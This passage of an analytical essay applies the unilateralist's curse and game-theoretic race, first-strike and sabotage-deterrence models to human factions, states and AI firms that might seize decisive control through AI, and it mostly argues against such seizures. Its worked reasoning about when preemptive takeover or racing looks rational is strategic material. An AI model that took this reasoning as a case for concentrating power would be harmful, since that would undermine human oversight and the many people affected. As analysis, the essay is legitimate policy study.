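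But a faction that works this out should not set q to zero. If each of the other four acts with a 16 percent chance, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.841^4, or 50 percent. Suppose the faction thinks a rival's seizure would be worth −1, which is correct. Its baseline is now −0.5, so it acts if its error exceeds 0.5 instead of 1, which happens 31 percent of the time. The other four can reason the same way, which raises q to 77 percent. The baseline falls to −0.77, each faction acts 41 percent of the time, and q rises to 88 percent. If p is the chance that a given faction acts, the process stops when both of these equations hold:

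p = 1 − F(1 + qR)

q = 1 − (1 − p)^4

For R = −1, that happens when each faction acts 47 percent of the time and q is 92 percent. The chance that at least one acts is then 96 percent.

In this example, rivalry raises the chance of a harmful seizure from 58 to 96 percent, even though every faction is right about its rivals and about the chance that one of them will act. The factions err only in judging their own seizures, and those errors are unbiased and would occur without rivalry too.

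If factions think worse of their rivals, the process goes faster. With R = −3, the first step lowers the baseline to −1.5, so each faction acts 69 percent of the time. After one more step, q is 99 percent.

| Value given to a rival's seizure (R) | Each faction acts | At least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals ignored (q = 0) | 16% | 58% |
| −1 | 47% | 96% |
| −2 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 98% | over 99.9% |

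The result depends little on the assumption that each faction expects to win. If a faction expected to win only half the time when another also tries, the 96 percent would fall to 93 percent. A failed attempt brings no losses of its own in this example, and the faction would have faced a rival's victory anyway. Fewer factions would try if attempts brought losses or started wars.

The result also holds with two factions. The ordinary curse then produces a harmful act 29 percent of the time, but if each faction puts the other's seizure at −3, each acts 97 percent of the time. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that may destroy them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and whether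 a given level of activity is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. Adding more players makes the contest less reckless, whereas it makes the ordinary curse worse. It's therefore unclear that merging many AI projects into two national ones would make anyone safer.

Expectations matter even more when seizing control is obviously bad. Suppose any seizure is worth −3, and each of the five factions thinks a rival's would be worth −5. If nobody expects a seizure, the chance that anyone attempts one is under 1 percent. If everybody expects one, each faction acts 98 percent of the time. Either expectation proves correct, even though the factions have the same information and values in both cases. The tipping point is when q, the chance that some rival acts, is about 34 percent. Above that, fear drives q towards certainty, and below it q falls almost to zero.

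This makes it dangerous to treat a race as a given. The research group AI Impacts warns on its blog that people justify giving up on coordination by citing the need to win, because they presume that the others are "immovably committed" to winning. In the last example, that presumption would be self-fulfilling.

Rivalry can also make the estimates worse. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, models two players who can each investigate a risky, irreversible step before taking it. Whoever takes it first gets more, and neither can see what the other has learned or done. If both begin fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which they immediately choose at random between the risky step and a safe one, without investigating. This equilibrium exists even if information is free, because time spent learning gives the rival a chance to act first.

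Secrecy is important to this result. Bai contrasts the result with a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, in which each player can see when the other takes the risky step but may not see when the other gives up. A player who sees that the other hasn't acted must consider that it may have found bad news and quit, so the player investigates for longer. Both papers model commercial competition, but a seizure prepared in secret looks more like Bai's model. If haste doubled the spread of the five factions' errors, the chance of a seizure worth −1 would rise from 58 to 84 percent, even before any faction worried about its rivals.

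### If someone will seize control anyway

Rivalry does remove the curse in one case, when another faction will certainly seize control if we do not. Then q is 1, and we should act if our seizure would be better than theirs. Everything the two seizures have in common cancels out, so it no longer matters whether anyone should have such power, which is the question the most optimistic agent gets wrong in the original model. If q is 0.9, that question still has a tenth of its original weight.

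An advocate of preemption can therefore escape the curse only by showing that a seizure is certain whatever the factions do. The 92 percent in the example does not show this, because it comes entirely from the factions' fear of each other. Each faction is right that someone else will probably act if it doesn't, but the five together could have reduced the risk to zero with an agreement they all trusted.

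Even when the escape works, a faction still has to decide which faction should have control, and it can get this wrong too. If five factions share a standard of what is best and each thinks it would be the best holder, at least four are mistaken. If each means only that its own control would be best for itself, all five can be right, but none has given anyone else a reason to accept its control.

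Suppose the five factions are equally good and each judges itself with an independent error. On average, the most confident faction overrates itself by about 1.16 standard deviations. If confidence makes a faction move sooner, that faction is the most likely to act. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse, in which someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures, which give an average overestimate of 0.85 standard deviations for the best-looking of three equal options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

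Comparing oneself with a rival is also harder than judging either alone. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and equal in size, the error in the difference is about 1.4 times as large as either. It is larger if the errors go in opposite directions. For example, a government that is too ready to believe its own side of a dispute will make the same mistake twice over, thinking too well of itself and too badly of its rival. Mistakes that raise or lower both estimates together, such as a wrong view of how easy AI is to control, have little effect on the ranking.

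### Correcting for being the most confident

Bostrom and colleagues propose a correction based on how rational bidders avoid the winner's curse. A bidder should estimate the prize's worth on the assumption that everyone else valued it less, since the bid wins only in that case. Similarly, an agent considering a drastic step should assume that its own estimate of the step's value is the highest and that everyone else would refrain. If anyone else would act, the step will happen anyway, so the agent's decision matters only if everyone else would refrain.

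The agent then applies Bayes' rule, weighing each possible true value by its prior probability, the likelihood of the agent's own estimate given that value, and the likelihood that everyone else's estimates would be too low for them to act. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a true value and errors that both follow standard normal distributions. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. For five, the same calculation gives about 1.13. If all five use that threshold instead of zero, the chance that at least one takes a step worth −1 falls from 58 to 8 percent, while the chance that they all miss a step worth +1 rises from almost nothing to 5 percent.

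Armstrong (2012) proves in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that a correction like this is stable. If identical agents who cannot communicate all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by deviating alone. A small change by one of n agents has exactly one nth of the effect of the same change by all of them, so if the group cannot gain from it, neither can the individual. But the proof assumes that the agents judge every outcome alike, which rivals don't, so a change that is bad for the group may be good for the faction that makes it.

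Rivals also make the correction itself more complicated, because a faction's decision now matters in two cases. If V is the value of its own seizure and w is its chance of beating a rival that also tries, the gain from acting is

(1 − q) × V + q × w × (V − R).

In the first part, nobody else would have acted, so there was no rival to preempt, and the others' restraint is evidence that a seizure is a bad idea, as in the original model. In the second, somebody else would have acted, and only the difference between the faction's seizure and the rival's counts. The preemption argument describes the second case and tends to leave out the first. A faction that hears little from its rivals should keep in mind that they may have considered a seizure and rejected it.

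The correction also applies to the ranking of rivals. A faction can assume that it has the highest opinion of itself among the five, and ask how much of that opinion is probably error. The answer depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences between factions. Suppose the factions' true merits vary with a standard deviation of 1, and their errors in judging themselves do too. On average, the most confident of the five will place itself 1.6 above the typical faction but really be about 0.8 above it. If the errors are twice as large, it will place itself 2.6 above and really be only 0.5 above. The faction should make the same adjustment to its opinion of the rival, since the faction that acts is probably also the one with the lowest opinion of the others.

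Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse likewise combines each noisy estimate with a prior estimate. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker may have no way to get the probabilities this requires. This is a serious problem here because there is no record of past seizures of AI from which to learn how much their results differ.

### Votes, and a party that ignores them

Bostrom and colleagues consider several rules that would let agents follow the principle of conformity without any of this reasoning. Agents could pool their information and act on their average estimate. They could hold a majority vote, or each imagine how such a vote would go. They could also let the tallest of them decide, so that the decision doesn't automatically fall to the most optimistic. The last few rules follow the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", which lets agents keep their own opinions.

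The model gives these results for five agents with standard normal errors:

| Rule | A step worth −1 happens | A step worth +1 fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| Each uses the threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 1% |

Pooling information works best, but it depends on honesty, and rivals have reasons to exaggerate their progress or hide their doubts. Voting depends less on honesty, but it requires more trust that the others will obey the result.

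Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which one party won't abide by a group decision. Five nations can each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to vote and accept the outcome, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead regardless of the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the four might exclude the fifth from the vote, because it would be unfair for it to influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and because exclusion gives it an incentive to accept the outcome. They leave the question open. Excluding the fifth nation from the vote does not stop it from carrying out the project.

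The rival-adjusted example shows how much damage such a party does. Suppose four of the five factions agree to seize control jointly if at least three of them vote for it, and otherwise not to act. The fifth decides alone. Each side allows for the chance that the other will act. If each side values a seizure by the other at −1, the chance of any seizure is 19 percent, compared with 96 percent without the agreement. At −2 it is 24 percent, compared with near certainty without the agreement. But at −3 the agreement fails because the four and the fifth fear each other just as two single factions would, and a seizure is again almost certain.

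An unbound rival therefore does not by itself make voting useless. The four lose the benefit of their agreement only if mutual fear is severe, and they can reduce that fear by showing the fifth that they will hold back. A coalition formed to win increases that fear, even if its internal decisions are perfectly democratic.

A vote also raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote only among agents able to take a step favours those who wanted it enough to prepare for it, because it leaves out agents who once judged the step a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among leading AI developers would have this bias, and it would exclude nearly everyone whom a seizure would affect. The 2013 working paper by Bostrom and colleagues also describes a mafia cartel that any one boss could destroy by leaving, and that would last longer if the bosses adopted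 the principle of conformity. AI companies that agreed not to act without one another's consent might likewise become a more effective cartel without making anyone else safer.

### Critics of the curse

Bostrom and colleagues derived the curse for agents who act on their own estimates without considering what the others' restraint implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often forget this condition. In its example, several scientists each have to decide whether to publish a paper that may be dangerous. Publication is initially as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75 percent of the time. If five scientists all follow their impressions, one who favours publication changes the outcome only if the other four are against it. In that case the chance that publication is good is under 4 percent, so a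 rational scientist would not publish.

But if everyone stays silent for this reason, nobody can learn anything from the others' silence, and each scientist has reason to trust a positive impression again. The essay finds an equilibrium in which they act at random, and with 15 scientists, each one who favours publication writes the paper about 15 percent of the time. By the essay's formulas, a harmful paper then appears about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if they all simply follow their impressions. The essay calls rational agents "still rather lousy" and notes that majority vote does far better. If these 15 scientists voted, a harmful paper would appear less than 2 percent of the time.

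So the correction works, but only if people make it. The essay cites research showing impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions, but *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reports that the winner's curse is "robust in the laboratory", survives high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among people with a great deal of practice. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts professionally, did no better than students when they faced an unfamiliar auction.

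One of Cohen and Li's examples shows the mistake. A situation is good with probability ¾ and bad otherwise. The first player can see which it is and takes part only if it is good. The second player must decide whether to enter without knowing. If the first player takes part, the second gains 1 by entering. If the first player stays out, the second loses 1 by entering in the good state and 5 in the bad one. Since the first player stays out only in the bad state, the expected value of entering is ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 5, or −½. Someone who knows how often the first player stays out, but forgets why, uses the average loss across both states, which is 2, and values entering at ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2, or +¼. A faction can make the same mistake when it treats its rivals' inaction as an opening.

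According to an earlier study that Cohen and Li quote, the winner's curse is probably strongest in new markets and among participants who come and go too quickly to learn. Cohen and Li add that many of the relevant decisions, such as selling a company, happen only once. A seizure of control over AI would be rare and have little or no precedent, so it seems unwise to rely on factions to correct themselves.

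Stuart Armstrong, who proved the stability result, makes a different objection in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016). He accepts the theory but doubts that the curse matters in most of life, because societies have already built institutions that deal with it. A city could probably afford to start geoengineering alone, but he expects long and tedious international negotiations to settle such matters first. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, since later testing exists to catch the dangers. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who overestimate their own chances.

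All of these examples include a later check on the optimist, which a seizure of control lacks. Armstrong makes exceptions for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where he thinks the curse is important, and he named future AI as all three. Governments have paid much more attention to AI since he wrote, so "poorly regulated" fits it less well than it did, but his reply still offers little support for seizing control.

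The strongest case against the principle of conformity is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged that a warning of American missiles was false. It argues that people already face heavy pressure to conform, whether through ordinary loyalty or the threat of prison, and don't need a principle that adds to it.

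Bostrom and colleagues admit that universal conformity might have made history worse. They suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the curse may have done good by offsetting excessive deference to authority. In the 2013 version they add that humanity may have been lucky, and that a long run of luck is less surprising than it seems if the separate acts were all, in effect, one large bet on science. None of these replies shows that conformity would have been better in the past.

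But the essay's heroes are poor models for a faction that wants to seize control. Most of them resisted someone else's power or challenged an accepted view, and people could still disagree with them afterwards. Anyone who values dissenters should be especially worried by a step that lets one faction silence all of them. The essay accepts that caution is appropriate in areas such as weapons technology, though it describes well-meaning people acting alone as at most a minor factor there.

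Readers of the essay disagreed about how far history is a guide. One argued that new inventions can now have irreversible effects on everyone, and another replied that people in every age could have said the same. A third noted that the curse assumes people share an idea of the common good, which Galileo and the Church did not. This is a fair limit on the original model, because rivals disagree partly about values, and pooling information won't resolve that part. But a faction can still be badly wrong about how well its control would turn out by its own standards.

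### When one faction really is worse

Some rivals are still much worse than others, and a faction that ignored this would also be making a mistake. But a faction's own opinion of how it compares with its rivals is weak evidence. If every faction would call itself the best whether or not it was, the claim doesn't help us identify the one that is.

The opinions of uninvolved judges are more useful, because they were not selected for confidence in their own merits. Combining their opinions also makes them more reliable. Suppose two factions differ in merit by one standard deviation of a judge's error. A single judge will rank them correctly 76 percent of the time, and the average opinion of nine independent judges will do so 98 percent of the time. This improvement depends on the judges being independent. A commenter on the LessWrong essay imagines a population in which 90 percent of people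 take their opinion from the same guru, so their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. Nine allies who rely on the same intelligence reports have a milder form of this problem.

Agreement should also be easier to find when the gap is large. In figures Ben-Haim takes from Smith and Winkler, someone choosing between three options with true values of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 picks the best one 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random choice. With values of −2, 0 and 2, the figure rises to 92 percent. Even then, the choice may look better than it is. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that they had understated the expected disappointment, which shrinks more slowly as the gap widens than they first found.

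If independent outsiders agree that one faction is much worse, the preemption argument no longer works equally well for everyone. Suppose that faction's seizure would be worth −3 and anyone else's −1. The other four should still hold back unless the worse faction's chance of success is above one in three, and they should first try anything that would reduce that chance. If it stays above one in three, only one of the four needs to act, but they have to agree on which one, and each is a poor judge of that.

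## Theory: race and first-strike models

The agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model mean well and err only in their estimates. Most formal models of an AI race instead assume that players want to win and know the odds, yet these players can still end up in a race that leaves all of them worse off. A greater danger of catastrophe makes such players hold back in some models but not in others.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

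Suppose two states can each race for advanced AI or restrain themselves. Either one gets these payoffs:

| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If a state that races alone gets 4 points, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets one point more by racing than by restraint, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if neither raced. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still does better by racing. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* says that the argument "if we don't build it, they will" assumes this structure, and disputes the assumption.

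After a public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

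If racing alone has a payoff of only 2, the game is a trust dilemma, and each state now does best by matching the other's choice. If the other state races with probability p, the expected payoff is 3(1 − p) for restraint and 2(1 − p) + p for racing, so restraint is better when p is below one half.

In this second game, the belief that the other side will race can create the race. Suppose each state gives the other a 40 percent chance of racing. Restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so both hold back. Then a speech or a misread intelligence report raises one state's estimate to 60 percent. Restraint is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so that state races. The other state never wanted a race, but once it sees its rival racing it joins in, because racing now gives it 1 and restraint gives it 0. The first state will probably conclude that it was right about its rival. A state may even race against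 a rival it knows to be peaceful, if it thinks the rival might race out of fear.

The tipping point depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If restraining alone pays −3 instead of 0, restraint is best only while p, the chance that the rival races, is below 20 percent. Warnings about a rival's victory therefore make a race more likely even when they are accurate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), by contrast, gives each state 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. With those payoffs, restraint is best unless p is above 89 percent.

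Some company leaders describe their situation as a trust dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

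### Cutting corners to win

Racing is usually a matter of degree, since a developer can also go faster by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

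A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution is simple. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level s, and one of them cuts its own by a small amount x. Its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning in another team's place is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added x to the chance of a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

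s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Below this limit, doubling the enmity halves the safety level.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
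| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. So does a higher μ, which makes skill count for more relative to risk-taking. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win.

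Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the rival. In their model, it is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous, but it can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

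In this model, the preemption argument has the same effect as enmity. A team that comes to think worse of its rivals takes less care, even if it is right about them. The teams cannot decline to build the AI or agree to wait, so we can't use the model to find out whether a large enough danger would make them stop.

### Why a greater danger might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of AGI that works, I the cost of deploying it, and π the chance that it stays under control. If it doesn't, each player loses D. The player that deploys second, the follower, gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

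Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player prefers to lead if the first is larger than the second. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is

(1 − 2S)πV − I > 0.

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Suppose that the follower gets nothing, that V is 100, I is 10 and D is 1,000, and that AGI has an 80 percent chance of staying under control. The leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so deploying is bad for the leader, but letting the rival deploy is worse by 70. If D rises to 10,000, the expected losses are 1,930 and 2,000, still a difference of 70.

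In this example, a player will deploy if V is above 12.5, but the benefit of deployment exceeds the harm only if V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where both players deploy even though both would prefer that nobody did. A greater danger raises only the upper limit of this region. When D is 10,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 2,512.5.

Nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race only in that a state that refrains from a first strike survives. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −200, and the value at which a strike becomes attractive rises with D. With the same numbers, that value is 262.5, which is also where deploying AGI would have an expected payoff of zero.

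The effect gets worse if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. D then no longer cancels, and the gain from going first rises by D × (π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. The belief need not be true, and both players can hold it at once. In the example, if a player puts its own chance of keeping control at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, the premium is 100, and the gain from going first rises from 70 to 170. This player is more eager to deploy when the danger is greater, so Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race and might speed it up.

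Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a penalty that only the leader pays, which doesn't cancel out because it isn't in the follower's payoff. A penalty of D would be enough to close the suicide region, but Tan recommends 2D so that the leader counts its rival's losses as well as its own. No company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, and nobody could collect it afterwards, so the player would put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond before deployment. It would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Because the forfeit wouldn't depend on a disaster, it could also be smaller. In the example, a certain loss of 400 deters as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 2,000.

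The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, an advance promise to distribute extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea to Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Tan's example, the follower would have to receive about 49 percent of the value, and the required share approaches half as D grows. A court could hold a company to such a promise, but it is much harder to see who could hold a state to one after it had gained a decisive strategic advantage, the case where the cancellation effect is strongest.

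### Does holding back lower the total risk?

The cancellation effect depends on an assumption about the player that waits. Its rival deploys at once, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting cannot make anyone safer. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability q, and that both players get 0 if neither deploys. With nothing for the follower, deploying is better than waiting if

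πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

In the example, the left side is 70 and (1 − π)D is 200, so a player should deploy only if q is above 65 percent. If D is 10,000, q has to be above 96.5 percent. A greater danger therefore deters deployment unless the rival is certain to go ahead. Waiting can be better even if it only delays the rival. If the rival deployed once its chance of keeping control had risen to 90 percent, the expected loss would be 100 from waiting and 130 from deploying now.

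The two-by-two game gives the same result. Take the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, and add a 20 percent chance that any race ends in a catastrophe worth −10 to both states. Assume for now that this chance is the same whether one state races or both do.

| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −2 |
| Race | 1.2 | −1.2 |

If the rival races, racing is better by 0.8, and a worse catastrophe would not change that. Restraint is better by 1.8 if the rival also restrains itself, and a worse catastrophe would increase that advantage. The danger of catastrophe therefore changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the best choice if the chance that the rival races is below 69 percent.

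Much of the disagreement between the models is about these two columns. Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider both in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report for RAND. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default. This assumes that the players are in the right-hand column. A rival that is racing today might still stop if we did, but neither model can be used to determine whether it would, because that depends on the particular rival. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions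 for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself, because a system that could defeat every army would also endanger the state that built it. They conclude that even a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy makes mutual restraint the better outcome for both sides. But a non-negligible probability may not be enough to make restraint the best choice. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in the example, racing alone still has a payoff of 3.3, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint becomes the best reply to restraint only when the chance is above about 7 percent.

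They also admit that a state can rationally gamble with everyone's survival. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will go ahead. But the 20 percent depends partly on what China expects the United States to do, so an agreement that China trusted could reduce it.

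If joining a race makes it more dangerous, restraint can be right even against a rival that is certain to continue. Suppose that in the last table a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe above 20 percent, because both states would hurry. If the chance rose above about 27 percent, a state would do better by staying out.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Two states of unequal capability each decide whether to race or pause, and the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the value of winning. When that harm is small, both states race, especially if they are nearly equal in capability. When it is large enough, each pauses whatever the other does. At intermediate levels of harm, the outcome may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race. A smaller prize for the winner and uncertainty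 about how to build superintelligence both make a mutual pause easier to sustain.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. In their model, a state that pauses develops AI more slowly but can still win. These assumptions guarantee that pausing lowers the total risk, because the careful state sometimes finishes first. A state under an ordinary moratorium would give up that chance. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they expect it to grow as people become more worried about losing control. Most of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which may be weak evidence of how a government values that risk.

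Slowing AI development helps only if people learn something useful in the extra time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level that safety research can handle. Developers who cannot slow down will have made less progress on safety by the time they reach each new capability level. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that slowing down can also increase the danger. Part of the danger comes from having a powerful system in use at all, and this part grows with every month spent at that capability level. If safety research achieved nothing, slower development would only prolong the exposure, and in Gan's model even perfectly coordinated companies would not choose it.

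### Attack before the rival succeeds

A state that bids for dominance also has to withstand its rival's response. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of this response could deter such bids, in a system they call mutual assured AI malfunction. According to the summary in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the United States and China might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

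The threat works by making racing alone less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone has a payoff of 4. If the rival had a 50 percent chance of wrecking the project and leaving the racer with nothing, the expected payoff would fall to 2, which would turn the game into the trust dilemma. Any chance above 25 percent would make restraint the best response to a rival's restraint. The states would not have to like or believe each other, as long as each could see what the other was building. But each would still race if it expected the other to.

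The threat also has to be credible, since an attack could start a war. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival came to dominate it, an attack would have an 80 percent chance of stopping the rival's project, and the expected loss from retaliation is 30. The state should attack if it thinks the project has more than a 37.5 percent chance of leading to domination. A leader who promises permanent military superiority raises that estimate. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. They add that an attacker might expect to contain the conflict by striking only the data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

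According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing. It might hide the project, but the electricity, construction and supply chains would probably give it away. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, which requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Espionage gives a rival an alternative to war, because it can keep up by stealing the leader's models. Security strict enough to prevent the theft removes that alternative and also tends to concentrate the project in one place, where a single attack could destroy it.

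This is a strong argument against an openly declared bid for dominance, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage to keep the peace. A nuclear power can still retaliate after an enemy has attacked, so it doesn't have to act on a warning that may be false. Sabotage works only before the project succeeds, so a state that waits for better evidence may wait too long. The preemption argument therefore applies here too, except that it supports an air strike instead of a research programme.

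It is also unclear what would count as a bid. A superintelligence project may be hard to distinguish from civilian AI when the most advanced systems are commercial products, though Katzke and Futerman expect the distinction to be easy. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of a model kept elsewhere, so an attack might only delay the project. The threat of attack also doesn't stop a faction inside a state from using the state's own AI to take power, unless foreign governments notice in time and care enough to intervene.

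### Hidden progress

Both deterrence and mutual restraint require each side to know roughly what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies two firms that can develop AI at any speed from zero to full, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below full. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. The risk depends only on the leader's capability, so a follower that slows down does not directly reduce it.

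Suppose the danger is a constant rate λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because the gain from racing exceeds the expected loss from the danger even for two firms that trust each other. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a mutual race is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between these values, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the trust dilemma. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

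Unlike in Tan's model, greater danger deters the firms here, because both can keep earning profits, whereas Tan's follower gets almost nothing. A leader that slows down also protects its own profits by making both firms safer for a time. Which model fits better depends on whether a lead in AI can become decisive. Companies that compete for customers look more like the firms in this model, while states that expect the loser to be at the winner's mercy look more like Tan's players.

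In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, however, the follower races until it has caught up, and then both advance together at the speed of safety research. The leader therefore has to give up its lead to get this slowdown, whereas Amodei and Anthropic want democracies to slow down and also keep a lead of a year or more.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag, the firm can race in secret for that long and keep the lead it gains, even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 units of time when λ is 0.9, but only about 0.20 when λ is 0.7, because the firms then have less to fear from racing. Above the upper boundary, the lag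 makes no difference. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag.

*Racing to Ruin* models a firm that stops for good and has to wait for its rival to notice. If that takes too long, both may race until disaster strikes, even though each would stop at once if it were sure the other would follow. Fudenberg and Koh then allow that the rival may be a firm that will never stop. In their numerical example, where a firm takes two units of time on average to notice a stop, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival has at least a 17 percent chance of being reasonable. The firms can sustain an agreement to stop at the same moment if that chance is at least 9 percent. These thresholds are low because the example assumes a very high risk of disaster and a long future to lose. A faction that shared those assumptions would need to be almost sure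 that its rival would never stop before it could justify racing.

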